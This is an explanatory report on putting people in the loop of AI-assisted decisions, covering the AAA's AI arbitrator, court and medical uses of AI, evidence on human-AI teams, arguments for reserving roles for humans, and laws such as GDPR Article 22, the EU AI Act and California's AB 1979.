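The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which provides private alternatives to court, has built AI drafting into its procedure, whereas staff in the federal cases used chatbots informally. Its AI arbitrator launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). Both parties must agree to use it.

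The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes software that summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then identifies and analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits the issues and comments on the analysis. Finally, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

The first check is good because each party knows its own case and has every reason to correct a bad summary. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. The arbitrator also reads a complete answer before writing one. In the medical studies, people in that position often gave up correct judgements.

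The published results concern time and money. The AAA claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, posted three weeks before the launch, gives the same figures and attributes them to early testing. As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to it. The 20–25% figure also seems inconsistent with the AAA's claim, in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that the time falls from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a cut of 40–50% if the ends of the two ranges correspond.

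A more useful figure would be how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft, and how often they are right to. This matters more in arbitration than in court because American judges can rarely overturn an award. They generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg that he doubts one invented citation would be enough to overturn one. A litigant named LaPaglia challenged an award by accusing the arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

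The AAA also sells a simulator that uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from one side's papers. A company could use it to test several versions of an argument and file the one with the best predicted outcome. How well this worked would depend on how easily arguments sway a model, which is the subject of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026).

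### Brazil's drafts and Estonia's "robot judge"

In February 2025 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for most non-constitutional questions, introduced STJ Logos, a generative AI system that drafts parts of decisions and helps staff assess whether an appeal is admissible. Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted the following month, requires judges to check and revise what such systems produce and keeps them fully responsible for the decision. There seems to be no independent measurement of how much judges change the drafts. The court's caseload is so large that they may have little time for each one.

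In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, in which it denied having a project to build a robot judge. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps such as uncontested payment orders. The often repeated claim that Estonia had put a robot judge in charge of small claims spread from a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the ministry wanted an AI to decide disputes worth less than €7,000.

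### Models and judges on the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal, based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o, and Posner and Saran could not make the model decide more like the judges by changing its instructions.

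Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In it, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

These results count in the models' favour, because two people with the same case should get the same answer, and the bail studies found that judges fell well short of that. But the experimenters had settled the facts in advance and chosen questions with a governing rule. A trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe before any rule applies, or what to do when two rules conflict.

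Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes this approvingly, along with their argument that GPT must be the worse judge because it decided like a student. But students may be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore how likeable a defendant seems. A judge who is moved by a sympathetic portrait also hasn't necessarily noticed that a rule is unjust. The experiment shows that the judges followed precedent less closely, but it doesn't show that their decisions were wiser.

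A better reason for caution is that models disagree with one another, even when each is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 in only 3.9% of cases. The models were giving advice, not deciding cases, and binding law might bring their answers closer together. Still, a court that adopted one model could settle an open legal question by its choice of supplier. When human judges disagree, a higher court can choose between their answers, whereas one model's mistake would recur in every similar case, as the coding error did in Arkansas.

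A model's ruling should also stay the same when irrelevant details are added to a case. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests this by adding sentences such as one giving the judge's religion or savings. A court could run a similar test before adopting a model and after every update.

Language models may be worse at writing judgments than at answering questions about the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models did well enough on the multiple-choice part of the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. When other models marked the answers, their marks often differed from the official examiners'. Newer models might well pass. The differences in marking are a warning to courts that would use one model to check another's draft, as the New York lawyer did with his brief.

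Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its answer. He concedes that human judges' published reasons often differ from their motives too. His preference for people is clearest when the arguments are evenly balanced and he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This claim is more about the right to be heard by a person than about accuracy.

### Guidance for judges

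Posner cited surveys in which most federal judges reported using AI tools in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and disclosed this in an opinion, though the answer did not decide the case.

The federal courts issued interim guidance on such uses on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarises it in a letter to Grassley. Under the guidance, judges and staff should not delegate decisions on cases to AI, should take extreme care when using it on new legal questions, and should independently verify everything it produces. They remain accountable for all work done with AI. The guidance leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and its recommendations are not binding. In England and Wales, guidance first issued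 in December 2023 also makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

Some judges and law professors told Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that Neals's ban goes too far and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology. A complete ban is also difficult in practice. Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI, and both judges' citation-checking software contains AI. According to Lawfare, a judge's usual options are to avoid the most advanced models, try them through a personal account on consumer terms, or rely on whatever the legal research companies supply.

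Checking that a case exists takes a minute, but checking a summary of the case file means reading the file, which is the work Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity to shorten. A court that took the guidance literally and verified everything would save little time on such summaries. It would save more on tasks where checking is quick. For example, software could search a long record and give the page for each passage it finds, so that the clerk can read the original.

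## Arguments for and against reserving roles for people

A court might want a person to decide a case even where checking an AI's draft saves no time. People who want to reserve roles for humans argue that a person catches errors, takes responsibility for the decision, listens to those affected, offers real care, or maintains skills that everyone will need if the software fails. Better software would weaken only some of these arguments.

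### Catching errors

A person who checks software's output can make the final decisions more accurate, because people make different mistakes from software and often have information it lacks. But this works only if the person leaves most of the correct output alone. The dermatology physicians who used CORA did not do so reliably, and they made more errors with its help than CORA made by itself.

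*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake policymakers make when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect to get the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

The broadest test of combining people with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

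The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. An AI that was right 73% of the time raised people's accuracy at classifying pictures of birds from 81% to 90%. The AI was equally accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and the two together reached 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

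*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the comparison for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths don't show whether the person added anything to the AI. In those 171, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

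AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers with little human oversight. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results agree with the 2024 analysis, which makes a gross mistake less likely.

Neither analysis shows that people are useless as checkers. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so it provides little evidence about other ways of combining the two. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory. The people judging birds and hotel reviews also had little information beyond the item and the AI's prediction, whereas Pittsburgh's call screeners could look up a family's records.

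If an automated system is wrong often enough, almost any human reviewer is worth having. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, treated silence as grounds for a fraud charge, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was still very high, at 44%, when a person reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but even a poor reviewer could have helped. Of every 100 automated findings, 93 were false, so a reviewer who wrongly rejected all seven true ones would still have reduced the total number of errors by catching eight false ones.

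As a system improves, the case for a general human checker weakens sooner than the case for a person who knows something particular about the individual. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be right for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness, who would refuse a transfusion. A doctor who has talked to the patient can correct the estimate without being better at statistics than the software. Experiments on standard cases mostly leave out this kind of knowledge, so their results may understate what people contribute in practice.

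### Answering for the decision

Someone harmed by a decision should be able to find a person who will explain it, put it right and, if necessary, pay compensation or accept punishment. Software cannot do this, so according to the accountability argument, a person must approve each decision and answer for it. But the person who approves a decision may have had little influence over it, and a developer or a hospital's managers can answer for a decision without having approved it.

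The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues point out that this also protects the people who designed, bought and installed the technology.

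One example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed some safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

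Doctors fear the same treatment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a BMJ article, describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to justify herself in writing, and she may face a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

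Medical Protection, which helps doctors defend themselves against claims, makes the legal case in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). It warns that doctors could become a "liability sink" for faulty software. British product liability law dates from 1987 and covers mainly physical goods, so a patient harmed by standalone software may find it much easier to sue the doctor who followed its advice than the company that sold it. Medical Protection wants developers to be liable for defective AI even when nobody can prove they were careless, as a new EU directive allows.

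The danger is plausible but still mostly a forecast. Medical Protection's two cases are hypothetical, and it acknowledges that the number and nature of claims may not be clear for years. It also has an interest in moving liability away from its members. In one of the cases, AI finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, which reassures the radiologist, and he misses a cancer. He had the image and the training to read it, so he is not much like a helmsman with an unreadable screen. It seems right that he should share the blame with the developer, as Medical Protection proposes.

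In a lawyer's reply, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) argues that existing negligence law could already divide blame in this way. A court could ask whether the hospital tested the tool before buying it and whether the manufacturer exaggerated its accuracy. But Phillips concedes that nobody can predict the outcome, because there is no body of case law on medical AI. Patients also need someone they can realistically sue, and a developer may be abroad or insolvent.

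Most of the people from British healthcare interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* still thought clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for patients. Many disagreed about how much responsibility developers and hospitals should also bear. Price (2026), however, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that the idea of the physician's final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

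The argument from accountability establishes that somebody should answer for a harmful decision, but not that a person should sign every decision. A signature can make matters worse if it stops a court or an employer from looking further.

### A hearing before someone who can be moved

The argument from dignity applies even if software is more accurate than people. Its first premise is that a person facing prison or the loss of benefits is owed a chance to plead with whoever decides. Pleading makes sense only if the listener can grasp what the outcome would be like and change their mind because of it. If software can't do that, a person must decide.

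A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says that courts owe people a hearing before someone who can understand "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison. It also cites *Morgan v. United States*, an old American ruling that whoever hears a case must also decide it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision.

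*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the most developed reply. It examines several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and the chance to take part and give reasons, and finds that none supports it in general. Huq doubts that people always feel more respected by a human decider. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank someone in moments, dislike them on sight, and discuss their failings in public, so an impersonal machine might be less humiliating. He also argues that the hope of a judge's mercy cannot justify the right, because mercy is by nature a favour and nobody can have a right to it.

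Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions come true at the stated rate, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq's right is broader and includes fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment. People could enforce it in court, and it would direct attention to the system as a whole.

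The Arkansas care formula shows why that could be valuable. A kind official might have restored one woman's hours, but the coding mistake would have kept harming everyone else it affected. Under Huq's right, all of them could have challenged the formula itself, rather than only what the state had told them about it.

Individual review can make a system less accurate, as Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues. Suppose software gives 100 students low grades, 10 of them wrongly. Five of the 10 appeal and win. Thirty of the other 90 also appeal, mostly because they have determined parents, and six persuade the reviewer to raise a grade that was correct. There are now 11 wrong grades instead of 10, and the new mistakes favour students whose parents complained.

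But an audit can miss an individual error that a hearing would catch. Huq himself recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A system could be accurate for 99.9% of applicants, pass any reasonable audit, and still be wrong about her. She needed someone who would listen and had the power to correct the record, though that person need not have made the original decision.

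Huq also concedes much of the case for human judges, because he would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgements. On this view, a machine could predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a person would have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone. Sentencing is partly about blame, so much of it would remain with people even if the rest of Huq's argument is right.

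The public's preference for human deciders is harder to interpret. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though how the data had been gathered mattered far more to them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by AI. In that case, a right to a human decision could disappear if it rested on today's preferences, but not if it rested on the need to be heard.

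The argument that a human decision gives people the dignity of a hearing supports much less than many institutions claim. It applies only when the person affected can speak to the decider and the decider is free to act on what they say. A doctor who signs insurance denials in batches, for example, has not heard from any of the patients.

### Care as a relationship

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He objected to putting a computer in any role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, including those of judges and psychiatrists. His objection applies even to a machine that does the job well, so evidence that a chatbot reduces depression does not refute it.

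One argument for reserving care work for people is that part of being cared for is having somebody care about you, and a machine doesn't care about anyone. On this view, a machine can supply the lifting, feeding and conversation but not the care, so an institution that replaces its carers with machines takes something away from the people it looks after, even if they are clean, safe and content.

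Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in their 2006 paper *In the Hands of Machines?* that an older person who takes comfort from a robot's affection is mistaken about something important, and that it is wrong to encourage the mistake. They also predicted that care homes under financial pressure would use robots to reduce human contact, whatever the designers intended.

The point about deception seems the weaker of the two. A resident may enjoy stroking a robot seal while knowing that it is a robot, and someone with severe dementia may have no clear belief about what it is. A care home can test the prediction about human contact by recording how much time staff spend with residents before and after it buys a robot.

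Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) argues that people learn patience and empathy largely by looking after someone, often when it is tiring or unpleasant, and that they may become worse at caring for anyone if they hand all of that work to machines. Vallor does not reject care robots altogether, because an exhausted carer may care better with help. Her argument is more persuasive about families and society as a whole than as a reason to deny help to a nursing home worker who earns little more than the minimum wage and already has to be patient more often than most people.

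The usual reply to all three works is that many people have no loving carer to lose, only a rushed one, as in a short-staffed nursing home, or none at all. A human carer doesn't guarantee care in Weizenbaum's sense either, since a harried assistant may feel nothing for a resident.

But the reply is much weaker where the institution itself creates the shortage, as with NEDA's helpline. The argument from relationship also applies to only part of the job. It gives a reason to keep a person there to talk to a resident during a lift, but not to make that person do the lifting.

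### Keeping the skill and the power to refuse

According to the argument from skill, professionals must keep doing some of the work themselves, even when the software does it better, because people lose abilities they do not use. If a system fails, somebody must notice and take over, and only people who can do the task unaided can do that.

The weakest premise is that people lose their skills by relying on software, since the colonoscopy studies give little evidence of lasting deskilling. But those studies lasted a few years at most, so they cannot show what would happen to a profession whose members had never worked unaided. They would struggle to judge whether a new version of the software was better than the old one, because they would have no independent standard for comparison.

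Practising without AI would also mean worse care for some patients. In the pooled colonoscopy trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain holds in ordinary use, doctors who worked unaided in one procedure out of ten would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 1,000 patients. Simulators or recorded cases could provide some of the practice without affecting patients' care.

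Skilled people also need permission to act on their judgement. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. NEDA could switch Tessa off, but it was already closing the human service that could have taken over.

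In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint from June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinicians seldom have this power. They describe human oversight of medical AI as "more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot detect a pattern of harm to a particular group. Abulibdeh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on someone always being free to check in poorer countries, where a doctor may have an enormous number of patients. They want hospitals and developers to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the authority to suspend a harmful system.

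Abulibdeh and colleagues argue largely from social theory and do not measure how often oversight is symbolic. If ProPublica's figures are right, review at Cigna was a formality, but Pittsburgh's screeners often overruled their tool. Even occasional symbolic oversight matters, because patients rely on the promise that a person will check the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, worries that such promises can make a faulty system look legitimate.

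### Different reasons, different jobs

Policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for doing this, some more admirable than others. Each reason implies a different job, and the table lists suggested requirements for each job.

| Reason for adding a person | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors, unsuitable decisions or bias | Skill and information the system lacks; for bias, a view of many cases at once |
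| Taking over when the system fails | Regular practice and a safe way to switch it off |
| Justifying the decision | Knowledge of the actual grounds for it |
| Respecting the dignity of the person affected | Time to listen and power to change the outcome |
| Being accountable | Control that matches the blame |
| Standing in, to show that something has been done | A signature |
| Slowing the process down | Freedom from speed targets |
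| Preserving a job | A salary |
| Helping people use the system | Patience and a good knowledge of how it works |

One person can fill several of these roles, but some of them conflict. A judge must be open to sympathy to give someone a real hearing, but a person responsible for keeping decisions consistent would have to resist appeals to sympathy. The judges in Posner and Saran's experiment did not resist them.

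Accountability can also make errors harder to correct. The threat of blame made the Virginia officer who opposed release in rape cases more careful about the agency's reputation, but not about whether a particular defendant was dangerous. A court could reduce this problem by having someone outside the agency review a random sample of decisions, including those that kept people in jail, so that officers would have to answer for unnecessary detention as well as for release.

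## Laws that require a human, and whether they work

Legislators in Europe and the United States have written many rules that put a person between software and the people it affects. The rules contain four different requirements, and an institution could meet each of them without really reviewing a case.

| What the law demands | Example | How to comply without real review |
|---|---|---|
| No important decision may rest solely on automation | Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | Have an employee approve the output |
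| People must be able to oversee the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Provide an override button that staff have no time to use |
| A licensed person must decide | California's SB 1120 and Arizona's HB 2175, on insurance denials | Have a doctor sign quickly |
| AI may not fill the role | Illinois's therapy law | Call the service something other than therapy |

Most of these laws are too new to judge by their results. Article 22 has applied since 2018, but Article 14 does not apply yet and Arizona's law took effect only in July 2026.

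### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with them makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

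The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could have an employee approve every refusal its software recommends, then claim that a person decided.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a lender refused a man credit on the basis of his SCHUFA score, and he asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score and erase his data. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about him, because the lender was free to use the score as it liked. The judges disagreed, ruling in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as National Law Review reports. Otherwise the man would have had no way to get an explanation,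 since the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency would not have owed him one.

The ruling's test is how people use a score rather than who signs the decision, which is an improvement. But it's hard to prove how strongly someone draws on a score. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. That suggests the lenders relied on it strongly, but they might have refused many of those people anyway. Similarly, the judge in Dane County would have agreed with most of the risk tool's recommendations without seeing them. To measure reliance, a court would need to know what the lender's staff decided without the score, and few lenders keep such records.

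Article 22's other weakness appears in medicine. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a clinician usually remains the formal decision maker, so most medical AI falls outside the article. Involving a doctor to protect the patient may therefore weaken the patient's legal claim to an explanation. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a patient's right to human intervention probably applies at the end of the process, when someone can confirm or change an automated decision. If the hospital involves a doctor earlier, the decision is no longer solely automated and the patient loses that right.

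The SCHUFA ruling may help some of these patients. If a radiologist nearly always adopts the software's answer, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. A court might not agree, because SCHUFA was a separate company selling scores to others, while a hospital runs its own software. But the possibility gives hospitals a good reason to record what their doctors concluded before seeing the software's answer.

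Ankolekar also cites the AI Act, which requires organisations to explain certain decisions based on a high-risk system, even when a person made the decision. The duty covers listed uses, including emergency triage and eligibility for public benefits, but not most diagnostic software.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but that draft is not final.

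### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes many medical devices, and systems that mark students' work, decide who gets public benefits or help judges interpret the law. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

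*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines what the AI Act's duty of human oversight would mean for software that reads prostate scans and clears some of them without a radiologist. Although the software sends uncertain scans to a person, staff must also be able to override it when, for example, the image is poor or the result doesn't fit the scan, and they should record why. The EU's older rules on medical devices contain no specific duty of human oversight.

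Article 14 addresses a problem that Article 22 does not, because it puts a duty on designers. Under such a rule, the maker of the steering display on the USS *John S. McCain* would have been accountable for its tiny type.

The clause on automation bias is weaker, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Skitka found that explicit training about the bias did not reduce omission errors. A maker could warn about over-reliance in the manual and leave the overseer aware of the bias but no better at resisting it.

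When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Each is supposed to reach their own conclusion, as in double reading in breast screening. But both start from the same match, so they may make the same mistake.

Nobody can yet test how well Article 14 works, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to amend the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the amendments entered into force in July. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as education and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will mostly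 be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. A hospital that buys a tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

### California's AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is much milder than earlier versions. The table shows how the main duty changed between drafts, using accounts by the California State Assembly, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

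| Version | What a hospital or practice had to do |
|---|---|
| Before the April amendments | Not use AI to replace the judgement of licensed professionals |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July, and as signed | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement when the software informs a patient's care |

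The change from *exercises* to *retains the ability to exercise* matters most. A doctor who accepts a hundred recommendations without reading them would have broken the April rule, because she exercised no judgement. She retained the ability to exercise it, which the signed law does not require her to use. The text sets no minimum review time and does not mention approving recommendations in batches. Even Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the duty as ensuring that a provider *exercises* independent judgement, the wording the legislature removed.

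The amended wording, which was signed into law, could be easier to enforce than the stricter version if the authorities treat adequate time as one of the "reasonable steps". An inspector can't see whether a doctor relied "solely" on a recommendation, because the doctor can always claim to have thought about it, but can find out how many cases the hospital gave her, what it taught her about the software and whether it disciplined people who disagreed with the software.

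However, it is unclear who would enforce the law against a hospital. The July version set penalties for health facilities, clinics and physicians. The signed section gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and lets licensing boards seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. It sets no penalty of its own for a hospital that leaves its doctors too little time, though it preserves any remedies available under other laws.

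The law also bans clinics from letting AI independently perform a clinical function legally reserved for licensed professionals, or letting it direct unlicensed staff to perform one. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* gives prescribing drugs and ordering tests as examples. A California clinic therefore could not let AI renew prescriptions on its own, as Doctronic's system is meant to do in Utah once physicians stop reviewing each renewal.

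It is less clear that the ban will stop anything California's hospitals do now. World Journal, relaying a report by the Mercury News, says spokespeople for the bill's author, Assembly member Mia Bonta, and for its sponsor, the California Nurses Association, gave no examples. One possible test is a complaint that a health workers' union filed in July against Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group. The union alleges that an algorithm, unsupervised by a licensed clinician, recommended levels of care for people seeking mental health treatment. Kaiser says clinicians make its care decisions.

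Weakening the bill also reduced opposition to it. In an earlier letter for the California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk objected that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The association was neutral on the final version, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Bonta had cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model, and had warned that a human in the loop was no panacea. The duty in the signed bill still leaves it mainly to clinicians to notice such a model.

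### Laws on insurance denials

Legislators have been stricter with insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source.

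Both laws let software help approve care. It is sensible to be more lenient about approvals than denials, because a wrong denial does more harm to the patient than a wrong approval and most patients never appeal. Medicare's WISeR pilot follows the same principle. Arizona's phrase "another source" is also useful because it can cover a nurse or a contractor as well as a computer. A rule aimed only at AI would miss the mistakes of human reviewers who overlook documents.

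The word "individually" also seems to rule out signing in batches, while AB 1979 does not. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes how a large insurer's software can produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. The article comes from a company with an interest in insurers' systems, but its description fits the allegations against Cigna.

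Arizona's law doesn't set a minimum time for an individual review. At five minutes each, reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. That would have occupied about 70 doctors full time for two months. An insurer that had to pay for that time might decide that many of the denials were not worth making.

These state laws are unlikely to help patients like Gene Lokken. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, as it overrode most of the claims in his family's lawsuit.

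### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include passed and proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about American risk scores, such as the Allegheny tool. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions get meaningful human review.

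Green finds that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can therefore make bad algorithms look legitimate. Officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. Agencies and suppliers can then blame its errors on the employee who was supposed to catch them. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it someone might have asked whether the government should use the algorithm at all.

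The first finding is too broad as a general claim about people. Pittsburgh's call screeners, for example, limited the damage from wrong scores. But this exception doesn't justify the policies, because a law that only requires a human doesn't guarantee the information and time those screeners seem to have had.

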